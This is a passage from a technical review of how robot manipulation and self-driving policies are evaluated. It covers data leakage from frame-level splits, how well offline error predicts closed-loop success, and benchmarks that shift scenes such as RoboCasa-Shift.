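$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (v-\hat v)^2}{\sum (v-\bar v)^2}$$

where v is the true velocity, v̂ is the probe's estimate and v̄ is the average velocity in the test data. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

In an early version of the experiment, the researchers split the data by frame and obtained an R² of about 0.86. They later concluded that this score was spurious and came from leakage between adjacent frames. A simulated image without motion blur shows where things are but not how fast they are moving, so a probe given one image should fail unless position happens to predict velocity. Under a frame-level split, the probe can match the image to its episode and return the velocity from a neighbouring training frame.

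The published results use an episode-level split and come from released versions of LeWM, a world model of this type, on four simulated benchmarks (PushT, Reacher, Cube and TwoRoom). Velocity probes had an R² of −0.0026 to −0.0006 with one image and −0.0048 to −0.0018 with three consecutive images. Position probes scored about 0.94 to 0.98 on the same embeddings, so the probing method works.

This is a report of a corrected mistake, not a controlled comparison. Zhang and colleagues do not say which benchmark gave the 0.86 or how many images the probe received. The number of images matters because the change between consecutive ones reveals velocity. On a simulated pendulum without any leakage, a probe that received three images from another version of the model reached a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the true velocity, or an R² of up to about 0.9. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove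 that the split leaked.

Another test supports the near-zero scores for LeWM. It used pairs of PushT states with identical current images and opposite velocities, and changed the simulator's damping so that objects would keep moving. The true paths diverged by more than 230 pixels over six seconds, but the model predicted the direction correctly only 47.5% of the time, which is about chance. A team that believed the 0.86 might have used a model like this to plan a movement that has to stop at a target, even though the model could not detect which way objects were moving.

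### Three splits of an animated film

*The frame-level leakage trap* (Woo, 2026) compared three ways of splitting frames from 23 scenes of MPI Sintel, an animated film. Woo trained one network design under each split with three random seeds. The network separates each frame into reflectance (the colours of the surfaces) and shading (the light that falls on them), and the film's renderer supplies the exact answers for both.

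The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of error in decibels (dB). Higher scores are better, and a fall of 1 dB means about 26% more squared error. The last column of the table converts the differences in PSNR into percentage changes in squared error.

| Split | Training frames most like the test frames | Reflectance score | Squared error compared with random split |
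|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Adjacent frames | 17.65 dB | – |
| By time within each scene | Earlier frames of the same scene | 17.28 dB | 9% higher |
| By scene | Frames from other scenes | 16.16 dB | 41% higher |

Splitting each scene by time separates nearly all adjacent frames, but it removes only a quarter of the 1.49 dB gap. The same characters, materials and lights appear throughout a scene, so the network can learn a character's colours from the first part and reuse them in the second. Splitting each recording of the ball task by time would have the same weakness.

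In a second experiment, Woo compared frame-level and scene-level splits on three network designs. The frame-level scores were higher by 1.88, 1.97 and 1.60 dB. The design with the 1.97 dB gap has a gap of 1.49 dB in the table, so an estimate from three seeds can easily be off by half a decibel.

Longer training seems to widen the gap between frame-level and scene-level results. After 30 passes through the data, Woo's network scored 17.68 dB under a frame-level split and 16.08 dB under a scene-level split. With longer training, earlier versions of the project reached about 29 dB under a frame-level split, while the final network reached 15.98 dB on unseen scenes. The extra training apparently improved results only on scenes in the training data. Woo presents this as an observation because the versions were not matched.

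Changing the split also changes which frames are in the test set. Woo's scene-level test set has only about five scenes, and if they happen to be difficult, the score falls for a reason unrelated to leakage. This is a particular problem for shading, where the scene-level score was 2.36 dB below the random-split score but had a standard deviation of 2.09 dB across seeds.

### Adding test images to the training set

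An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the test set fixed and changing only the training set. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, using Cirrus, a Volvo data set of 6,285 images from seven drives in Silicon Valley. They trained an object detector on five drives and tested it on the 1,790 images from the other two. They then replaced training images with copies of randomly chosen test images, in steps of 10% of the test set, and repeated each step ten times.

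The detector's mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are correct, was 0.486 with no test images copied into the training set. It rose to 0.595 with 10% of the test images copied, 0.701 with 20%, and 0.835 with all of them.

The first 20% of copies produced 62% of the total rise. If each copy had helped only with its own image, that share would have been roughly 20%. A likely reason for the difference is that a copy also helps the detector with neighbouring frames. When a random fifth of a drive is in the training set, about three quarters of the remaining images are within three frames of a copy. Part of the rise may also come from training the detector on the roads used in the test. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, but it suggests that a small overlap between training and test data can cause much of the inflation.

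### Driving maps and repeated streets

Holding out whole recordings is not enough if the training recordings come from the same places. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is about this problem in online mapping, where a network predicts the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around a car from its current sensor data. The standard splits of the two dominant data sets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, keep each drive whole, but the cars drove the same streets repeatedly. In nuScenes, which covers about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures are 45.0% and 41.9%.

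The researchers divided both data sets again by region, so that training and test streets were in the same cities but did not overlap. This left about 1% of nuScenes samples within 5 metres of a training sample and none in Argoverse 2. They then trained existing methods on the original and new splits. Scores in this field are also called mAP, but they run from 0 to 100 and depend on whether predicted lines lie within 0.5 to 1.5 metres of the true ones. The score for one method, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. On average, scores fell by more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2.

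Two further results suggest that the cause was memorised streets rather than harder test regions. Under the original split, one network correctly drew a side road that no camera could see. It predicts from a single set of images, so it could not have used earlier ones, but it had trained on the same place. The researchers also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames for about the same number of steps. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points under the original split but by no more than 0.7 points on separate regions. A team using the original split would have concluded that denser sampling was a major improvement.

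The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same, but some conclusions about design changed. An earlier study had found that GKT was the best way to convert camera features into a view from above. On separate regions in nuScenes, GKT scored 19.0 and two alternatives scored 20.6 and 21.0, which is too close to say which is best. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as well had raised its published nuScenes score from 56.6 to 59.8. On separate regions, it brought no significant gain on nuScenes and none on Argoverse 2, where the score was 48.8 with and without it.

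*MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the regional split as the main benchmark for its mapping method and reports results on the original split in an appendix. The table gives the paper's nuScenes results for five methods.

| Method | Original split | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 50.3 | 19.0 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.4 | 26.1 |
| AugMapNet | 63.6 | 27.5 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 27.5 |
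| MapLightning | 77.7 | 35.3 |

MapTracker leads AugMapNet by 12.5 points on the original split, but the two score the same when the training and test regions are separate. MapLightning's lead over MapTracker grows from 1.6 points on the original split to 7.8 on the regional one. The split may not be the only cause of these differences, because Zheng and colleagues retrained the older methods for the regional split but took the original-split scores from earlier papers, which used different training schedules.

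They still use the original split for detecting vehicles and other objects. Road markings stay in place between visits, but cars move, so an earlier drive down the same street helps much less in detecting them. For a robot arm, the same reasoning applies to anything that stays put between recordings, such as a basket bolted to the board. Knowing where the basket is will also help in deployment if the robot will always work at that board, but if it will move to another room, the test has to include other rooms.

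### How often engineers encounter leakage

For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at one car manufacturer about software that interprets images from inside or outside the car. All six who prepared data or built and tested models had encountered data leakage, either at work or in academic or personal projects. The two system designers and two verification engineers had not encountered a specific case in their daily work.

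Most participants who had encountered leakage blamed how the data had been split. One engineer had pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. Another found drives through the same place in opposite directions, which look different in the images but show the same surroundings. One participant had deliberately allowed leakage in a pilot study because there was too little data, and that model was never released.

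The engineers who encountered leakage in industrial work said they caught it in feasibility studies or pilots, well before deployment. Several became suspicious because a score was too good, for example when there was little training data. Others used a pretrained vision network to compare images, or grouped recordings by GPS position. Some wanted a permanent evaluation set, with an automatic similarity check whenever someone adds new data.

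The interviews show that random splits occur in industrial projects, but not how often. The sample is small and comes from one company, and interviewees could report only the leaks they noticed. They could have missed a leak that raised a score by a believable amount.

### Separate tests for new episodes and new places

Some recent robotics papers avoid both problems by reporting separate scores for new episodes and new surroundings. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (Jangir, Mirakhor and colleagues, 2026) does this for Doppel, a world model that generates video of what will happen when a robot follows a planned movement. Doppel learns from recordings of several robots and of people. For each data set, 200 validation clips come from held-out episodes in familiar settings, and another 200 test clips contain an unseen laboratory (DROID), an unseen kitchen (Bridge) or unseen objects (RoboMIND).

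On new episodes in familiar settings, Doppel's PSNR averaged 1.00 dB higher across these three data sets than that of models that receive only the numerical actions. In changed settings, the advantage was 1.20 dB, so Doppel's gain doesn't depend on familiar surroundings. The average for changed settings combines new places with new objects, so the results for each data set are needed to tell which change is harder. RoboCasa365 similarly tests policies in new settings, using ten held-out kitchens.

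The experiments in this section concern perception and prediction more than control. The closest to control is the earlier example from Kim and colleagues, who split episodes by the target object's position and used probes to predict the robot's upcoming actions from image features. At the outlying positions, R² was still 0.612 with features from a network trained one way, but the probe could not predict the actions reliably with features from a network trained another way. Both networks were tested on the same split, so the comparison does not measure how much a more lenient split would have raised either score.

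None of these studies trains the same robot policy under both a frame-level and an episode-level split and compares the two offline scores with rollouts. A later section covers experiments that redraw the start states of a policy benchmark. We can't assume that a policy's score would be inflated by as much as the scores for the film or the driving maps, because the amount depends on how long the network trains, how similar the recordings are and how much of the answer stays the same from one recording to the next.

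Cowling's ball recordings would be enough for a direct test. A researcher could reserve every tenth frame of the 25 test recordings and train two copies of a policy on equal amounts of data. One copy would train only on the other 200 recordings. The second would train on the remaining frames of the test recordings in place of some of that data. The difference in action error on the reserved frames would measure the inflation. Rollouts with the ball in new positions would then show whether the copy with the lower error was any better at picking it up.

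## Studies that compare offline scores with robot runs

A policy with a low error on whole held-out episodes can still fail when it controls the robot. To find out how well offline scores predict success, researchers score a set of policies on recordings, run the same policies on a robot or in a simulator, and compare the two rankings.

A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is −1 when ordering the policies from lowest to highest error also orders them from highest to lowest success rate. A value near 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and a positive value means policies with lower errors tend to succeed less often.

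### Error and success within one type of policy

For the ball-picking task, Cowling trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 episodes, with each set including all the smaller ones. Cowling repeated most combinations with different random seeds, then scored 82 checkpoints on the 25 held-out episodes and compared the scores with 930 rollouts on the real arm.

More data helped every type of policy. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after training on 12 episodes and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. Going from 12 to 200 episodes also cut the action error on held-out episodes by 31 to 40%. Within each type, policies with lower error therefore succeeded more often.

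The number of training episodes alone could explain this correlation. To check, Cowling simulated rollouts that gave the same chance of success to all checkpoints of the same type that were trained on the same number of episodes, so the error carried no information beyond the number of episodes. Diffusion Policy appears twice in the results because Cowling also trained it on recordings with the motionless start trimmed off.

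| Policy | Correlation between error and success | Expected from the number of episodes alone | Correlation among checkpoints trained on the same episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The observed correlations are close to the simulated ones, so an engineer who knows how many episodes a policy trained on learns little more from its error. None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant, but this is a weak test because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts. A companion paper, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), reports that testing the same checkpoint twice changed the result by 2 successes in 10 on average. With that much noise, ten rollouts are often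 too few to show which of two similar checkpoints is better, and no offline score could reliably match a ranking based on them.

### Comparing different types of policy

With 200 training episodes, policies with higher error tended to succeed more often (correlation +0.90), which is almost the reverse of the expected ranking. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of training data.

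The +0.90 comes from five entries, two of which are versions of Diffusion Policy. Five entries in random order would give a value at least this high about 4% of the time. The comparison also puts ACT at a disadvantage, because ACT's error covers 100 steps and Diffusion Policy's covers only 24.

Comparing SmolVLA with π0.5 is fairer because the error covers 50 steps for both. At 200 episodes, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11 in the arm's joint units, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

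### Arms that never start moving

Almost all of that difference comes from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm never left its rest pose. With 200 training episodes, the arm moved in 21 of 40 rollouts. SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of those, close to π0.5's 73%. Across all amounts of data, the arm stayed at rest in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts and 96% of untrimmed Diffusion Policy's. This never happened with ACT or π0.5.

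Recordings of successful demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the operator always moved. The demonstrations begin with a pause, which lasts a median of 2.8 seconds and makes up 17.4% of all frames. The correct action during the pause is to hold still, so a policy that holds still scores well on those frames. The operator soon moves in the recording, so the policy's next inputs show a moving arm whatever the policy predicted. In a rollout, the images barely change while the arm holds still, so the policy can keep holding still until the 30 seconds run out. The policy that always repeats the previous gripper command fails in a similar way.

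Cowling tested this explanation by trimming the pauses from Diffusion Policy's training recordings. Across four matched combinations of training data and seed, the success rate rose from 5% (2 of 40 rollouts) to 49% (34 of 70). The policies trained on trimmed recordings had slightly worse offline scores, though the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because trimming also removed the easy motionless frames from the held-out episodes. Still, nothing in the scores suggested a large improvement on the robot.

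Averaging the network's weights over the course of training barely changed the offline error, but two untrimmed Diffusion Policy models trained this way started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for their counterparts without averaging. The averaging may not have caused this difference, because there were only two pairs, trained separately and tested on different days.

The dimmer light during the rollouts also contributed. When Cowling tested the same untrimmed Diffusion Policy checkpoints in brighter light, they started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. The held-out episodes came from the same recording sessions as the training data, so they couldn't reveal this sensitivity.

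SmolVLA's offline error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18), but strongly with success among the rollouts that did start (−0.81). This is the study's best evidence in favour of offline scores. However, Cowling does not report how strongly the number of training episodes alone correlates with success among these rollouts, so the amount of training data may again explain much of the result.

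All of these results come from one task, one arm and one operator. Training also ran for the same number of steps regardless of the amount of data, so each frame was used about 17 times less often with 200 episodes than with 12. A different task or training schedule could change both the ranking and how often the arm fails to start.

### Steering errors in simulated driving

Researchers working on self-driving cars found a similar problem earlier. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car from camera images in the CARLA simulator, while an automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. Each evaluation consisted of 25 trips to a destination. The researchers compared the share of completed trips with the steering error on recordings of the expert.

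In a new town with new weather, the Pearson correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39. Pearson's correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. The researchers report its absolute value, so 1 would be perfect agreement. They also left out the half of the networks with the worst offline scores, which makes the remaining ones harder to rank.

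Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The steering of the network that crashed was badly wrong for a short time during a turn. A mistake like this can cause a crash, but it has little effect on the average error over a long recording.

Adding camera views to the recordings improved the correlation more than changing the formula did. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers added images from two side cameras, pointing 30 degrees left and right. These images resemble what the car would see after turning away from the expert's path, so they test the network on some of the states that ordinary recordings leave out. With only the forward camera, the best formula reached 0.65. It measured only whether the network correctly chose left, right or straight ahead, regardless of small errors.

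That formula worked less well on harder routes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 models on longer routes through several towns and compared their offline scores with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The formula's correlation with the driving score was only 0.22. Another of the 2018 formulas had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.64 in the original study.

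Aich and colleagues obtained 0.69 by giving more weight to frames where the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and calculating how much its outputs varied. They also tried the method on small remote-controlled vehicles, where it worked well on short, controlled scenarios. On a longer outdoor route, however, plain action error had a higher correlation with the driving score.

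### Planners that ignore the cameras

On nuScenes, the street data set described earlier, researchers often score a planner by how far its planned path is from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. In 2023, two teams showed that a planner could do well on this test without any input showing the road.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a planner that also uses cameras. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an "impractical toy" that could not drive in the real world.

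Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the recent path because it came from the human driver and might have revealed part of the answer. They still obtained an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 0.46 metres for UniAD, another camera-based planner, in their tests.

The shortcut works because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so its current motion usually predicts the next three seconds well. Adding the turn command also lowered the error of Zhai and colleagues' planner from 0.35 to 0.29 metres. Researchers commonly derive this command from the recorded future path, labelling a clip "turn left" if the car ends up more than 2 metres to the left within three seconds.

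VAD also relied heavily on data about the car's own motion. When Li and colleagues replaced all its camera images with blank ones, it could no longer detect objects or road markings, but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, it planned highly impractical paths. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that a planner responds to what is on the road.

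Kerb collisions, a different offline measure, showed some of the difference between the planners. The camera-free planner's paths hit the kerb 2.93% of the time, compared with 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD. Neither team ran its planner in closed loop, so these studies show that a planner can use a shortcut to score well, but not how badly such a planner would drive.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

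Newer offline tests score the likely consequences of a planned path instead of its distance from the human's path. NAVSIM simulates the car following a single four-second plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Its score is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

where NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable surface, TTC how much time it leaves before a possible collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply the rest, so a serious collision reduces the score to zero however well the car does otherwise.

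In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA where other road users react to the car. They collected published results for 15 planners. Eight had scores on both benchmarks, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Higher is better on both, so this means strong agreement, unlike the +0.90 in Cowling's study.

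Three of the 28 pairs of planners changed order between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swapped first and second place, and SafeDrive fell from third to fifth, behind VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. Chance may explain some of these reversals. The driving scores in these pairs differ by 6 to 9 points, and the same planner's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall in the rankings to excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving. Their own data do not support this well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the planners that overtook it, and the version of the Bench2Drive score used in the comparison does not deduct points for slow driving, which is reported separately.

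They also tested the older measure, distance from the recorded path, on seven planners and found no significant correlation with closed-loop driving scores. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36, but the values in its table give about −0.14. UniAD had the smallest distance error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

NAVSIM's approach therefore looks much better than measuring distance, but eight planners are a small sample. They also differ in their sensors, network size and training data, and their driving scores range from 46 to 89. A test that separates such different planners may not show which of two similar versions of the same planner is better.

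### Scoring only the critical moments

One way to improve the offline score for robot arms is to leave out the frames where errors hardly matter. When a gripper moves a bottle, for example, it has to line up precisely with the neck to grasp it, but it can then carry the bottle high or low. Demonstrators vary most while carrying, which takes up much of the recording, so an ordinary average over all frames mostly measures differences that don't affect success.

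*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) computes squared error only within the critical intervals of each held-out recording, such as those involving contact, precise positioning or risky handling of an object. An AI model marks these intervals. The method also combines overlapping action chunks as the robot does during a rollout, and allows small timing differences between the policy and the demonstrator.

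Across 27 checkpoints in a simulated benchmark with 49 tasks, the method's score had a correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. Restricting the error to critical intervals, without the other adjustments, gave a correlation of −0.78.

The biggest difference appeared among five versions of one VLA trained on 20 to 100% of the data. Ordinary error ranked them almost backwards, with a correlation of +0.90, while the critical-interval score had a correlation of −0.70. In Cowling's study, ordinary error fell steadily as the data grew. Ordinary error therefore may not correctly rank even versions of the same policy.

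The method was less successful when the background and table texture changed. Its correlation was then −0.66, no better than ordinary error at −0.68. In tests on a real arm, Huang and colleagues ranked four policies at a time. The critical-interval score ordered them perfectly in several cases, but a random ranking of four policies would do so one time in 24.

It also matters who records the held-out episodes. Results were less consistent for two of the real tasks, where different operators recorded the held-out episodes and the training data. For unplugging in new environments, both scores had a correlation of +0.40, and choosing by either one gave a policy well below the best. A policy that has learned one person's way of moving gets a high error against another person's recordings, even if it does the task well.

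Scoring a policy on critical intervals would not detect an arm that never starts moving. The score would leave out the initial pause but test the policy on frames where a demonstrator had already brought the gripper to the object. Huang and colleagues recommend using the score to compare similar versions of a policy during development, and they still treat rollouts as the standard for measuring performance.

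### Scaling up one architecture

Researchers at Waymo, the self-driving car company, found a closer relationship between offline and closed-loop results by changing only the scale of training. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models of different sizes with one architecture on 447,000 hours of human driving. As they increased the computing power C used for training, the offline loss fell. The number of failures η in 30-second closed-loop simulations followed a similar curve:

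$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K$$

Here a, b and K are fitted constants, b is negative, and K is the number of failures that no amount of computing power would remove.

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo suggest that earlier studies found weak correlations because they compared models with different architectures, sizes and training objectives. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, provide some support for this. They combined several models that predict other road users' movements with several planners, and found that more accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving. Some models with up to 86% fewer parameters led to driving that was as good as with the full-size versions, or better. Baniodeh and colleagues did not test other architectures, although Wang and colleagues cite their report as evidence that the relationship does not hold across architectures.

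One weakness of the Waymo result as evidence for offline scores is that its closed-loop measure partly rewards imitation, just as the offline loss does. A simulated run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, but also if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) partly addresses this concern. Its imitation-trained model also collided and left the road less often with more training data, though the improvement levelled off at around 20,000 scenes.

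The other weakness is that larger training runs improved both measures, so the two would agree even if the loss only reflected the scale of training. Cowling's results show the same pattern with the number of episodes. To find out whether the loss provides any further information, researchers would need to compare models trained with the same compute and data.

### Choosing when to rely on an offline score

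An offline score can help a team decide when to stop training. In Cowling's study, ACT came within 2% of its final action error after 20,000 to 40,000 of its 100,000 training steps. Diffusion Policy, when trained on 100 or 200 episodes, was still improving at the end. But Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the arm, so the study did not test whether success levels off at the same point as the error.

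For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss on the held-out episodes rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error in their actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network removes noise, not how accurate the final action is. A network that has memorised its training actions pulls unfamiliar actions towards them, which raises the loss even as its final output improves. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended all of these runs a tenth of the way through.

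An offline score can also expose mistakes such as a faulty training recipe or an incorrect list of episodes, because the resulting policy scores differently from similar ones. It is less reliable for choosing the best policy. In 12 comparisons by Codevilla and colleagues, the network with the lowest squared error was the best driver only 6 times, although another of their formulas identified the best driver 10 times. Cowling also cites robomimic, an earlier study in which picking a checkpoint by its validation loss sometimes gave a policy 50 to 100% worse than the best one available. It is therefore safer for a team to use the score to remove clear failures and then run several of the remaining candidates.

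Some of the failures that recordings miss could still be tested for offline. Cowling proposes showing a policy the opening frames of held-out episodes, with the arm at rest, and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Until someone compares that test with real rollouts, finding out whether an arm will start requires running it. Cowling recommends reporting how often the arm starts in those runs and, separately, how often it succeeds once it has started.

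## Benchmarks that change the scene before the robot starts

Rollouts in the nominal condition only test whether a policy can complete a task in a scene much like the ones in its training recordings. To test it in changed scenes, evaluators apply static shifts before the rollout starts, such as moving the camera, dimming the lights or putting the basket on the other side of the board, and measure how much the success rate falls.

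THE COLOSSEUM (Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated benchmark that automatically varies the objects, textures, lighting and camera position in RLBench, an older set of simulated tasks. SIMPLER, another simulated benchmark, dates from the same year. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own benchmark with six earlier ones, including THE COLOSSEUM. Four of the six relied on hand-made tasks, often with fewer than 100 test scenarios, and none varied image noise.

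### Building the test set

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe each step of building a test set from RoboCasa365's multi-step kitchen tasks. They used it to test GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA VLA already trained on these tasks.

Building such a benchmark starts with a list of factors, each of which should change what the robot sees or where it starts without changing the goal. Wang and colleagues chose the brightness of the lights, the direction of the outside camera, the starting position of the robot's base and the sharpness of the images. They set three sizes of change for each factor, such as 2, 6 and 10 degrees for the camera.

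Designers should check the size of each change without running a policy. If they adjusted each size until a policy's success rate fell by a convincing amount, the results would partly reflect their adjustments, and the sizes would suit only that policy. Wang and colleagues instead loaded three start states of each task in the nominal condition and all 12 changed conditions. Software checked that each of the 156 scenes loaded correctly and that only the intended factor had changed. The researchers then inspected the images by eye.

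Each changed task also has to remain possible. If a shifted base puts the sink out of reach, every policy will fail. Wang and colleagues check only loading and rendering, so they could miss this problem. A stricter check would be to have a person complete each changed task by remote control while seeing only the altered images. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of each change and never combines a new goal with other changes, because some combinations would be impossible.

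The policy needs to be competent in the nominal condition, since one that succeeds in only 10% of nominal rollouts can lose at most 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues ran GR00T ten times on each candidate task and dropped the tasks with three successes or fewer. They ran the others ten more times and kept those with at least 12 successes across all 20 runs. Three of the first 12 candidates passed. The plan required at least four, so they screened four reserves, and one passed. The final tasks were soaking a pan (15 successes out of 20), rinsing a sink (14), stacking bowls in a cabinet (16) and washing lettuce (14).

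This screening limits what the study can show. It leaves out the 12 tasks that GR00T already did badly on. It also left GR00T as the only policy tested on the changed scenes, because SmolVLA succeeded in 1 of 40 nominal rollouts on the four tasks and π0 in 2 of 40.

Screening can also inflate the baseline. The nominal rollouts in the main study succeeded 59 times out of 80, the same total as in the screening. If they are the same rollouts, the nominal success rate is probably a little too high, because some tasks may have passed the screening by luck. A task with a true success rate of 55% would get at least 12 successes out of 20 about 40% of the time. Running new nominal rollouts after the screening would remove this bias.

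Wang and colleagues paired each changed rollout with a nominal one that had the same instruction, layout, objects and start state, and used software to confirm that the two simulator states matched before the change. GR00T builds its actions from random noise, so the same start could still lead to different movements. To prevent this, they gave both rollouts the same random seed. They also reused each random camera or base movement at all three sizes, so a camera that turns slightly left at the mildest level turns further left at the next.

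Finally, Wang and colleagues fixed the candidate tasks, the pass mark, the sizes and the success checks before they saw any results from changed scenes. The study ran four tasks from 20 start states each under 13 conditions, for a total of 1,040 rollouts.

### What paired rollouts reveal

GR00T succeeded in 73.8% of nominal rollouts. The table shows how each change affected the 80 pairs.

| Change | Size | Success lost (points) | Pairs that went from success to failure | Pairs that went from failure to success |
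|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 80% of normal brightness | 1.2 | 7 | 6 |
| | 60% | −2.5 | 5 | 7 |
| | 40% | 2.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Camera direction | Up to 2° | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| | Up to 6° | 18.8 | 21 | 6 |
| | Up to 10° | 13.8 | 18 | 7 |
| Base position | Typically 2 cm and 2° | 7.5 | 14 | 8 |
| | 5 cm and 5° | 15.0 | 19 | 7 |
| | 10 cm and 10° | 26.3 | 24 | 3 |
| Blur | Strength 1 | 18.8 | 22 | 7 |
| | Strength 2 | 51.3 | 44 | 3 |
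| | Strength 4 | 73.8 | 59 | 0 |

Turning the camera by up to 2 degrees changed the outcome of 8 of the 80 episodes, but the average success rate stayed the same because four episodes switched from success to failure and four switched the other way. An evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that turning the camera had no effect.

Wang and colleagues warn against reading the new successes as a benefit of the change. When a grasp is barely good enough, almost any small difference can decide whether the episode succeeds, including, perhaps, a new random seed. If every episode had a 74% chance of success and the two rollouts in a pair were independent, about 31 of the 80 pairs would have different outcomes by chance. Rerunning the nominal condition with new seeds would show how much of the sensitivity is specific to the camera.

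Pairing also makes the estimates more precise. For the 2-degree camera change, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 8. With two unpaired sets of 80 rollouts, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way.

In the table, success fell less with a 10-degree camera change than with a 6-degree one, but the difference is only four successes out of 80, so it may be luck. Results for single tasks vary even more. Success at soaking the pan fell by 0, 25 and 35 points as the camera change grew, while the other three tasks did not get steadily worse.

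The results also don't show that GR00T copes better with poor lighting than with blur, because the designers chose the size of each change and there is no common scale for comparing 40% brightness with a given strength of blur. A wider range of lighting or a narrower range of blur could reverse the ranking. This objection applies to every test set of this kind.

Measurements from the place where the robot will work can make the choice less arbitrary. In Cowling's laboratory, for example, the light during rollouts was 23 to 79% as bright as during the demonstrations. The dimmest of RoboCasa-Shift's three lighting levels is 40%, so the test set doesn't cover the darkest conditions in that ordinary room.

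### Where in the task the robot fails

A success rate also leaves out how far the robot got before it failed. Wang and colleagues divided each task into two or three milestones that the simulator can check. To soak the pan, for instance, the robot has to put the pan in the sink, add the sponge and turn on the water. A tracker records the last milestone the robot reached in order. To test the milestones, the researchers replayed 20 successful demonstrations, all of which reached every milestone in the expected order.

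The 6-degree camera change and the mildest blur each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points, but the robot tended to fail earlier with blur. Among the episodes that went from success to failure, it failed before the first milestone in 4 of 21 with the moved camera and 8 of 22 with blur. On average, it completed 44% of the milestones in the camera failures and 36% in the blur failures. These counts are small, so chance could explain the difference.

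The trend is much clearer across the three levels of blur, where the share of new failures that came before the first milestone rose from 36% to 59% and then to 100%. At the strongest level, GR00T never reached the first milestone, which suggests that it could no longer extract useful information from the images. When the camera was turned by up to 6 degrees, most of the new failures in the pan and sink tasks came at the last milestone, so an engineer would look for a different fault, such as poor aim at the tap.

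The tracker shows where progress stopped but not what went wrong. In a few pan episodes, the robot reached all three milestones and still failed RoboCasa's own success check.

### LIBERO-PRO and the fall to zero

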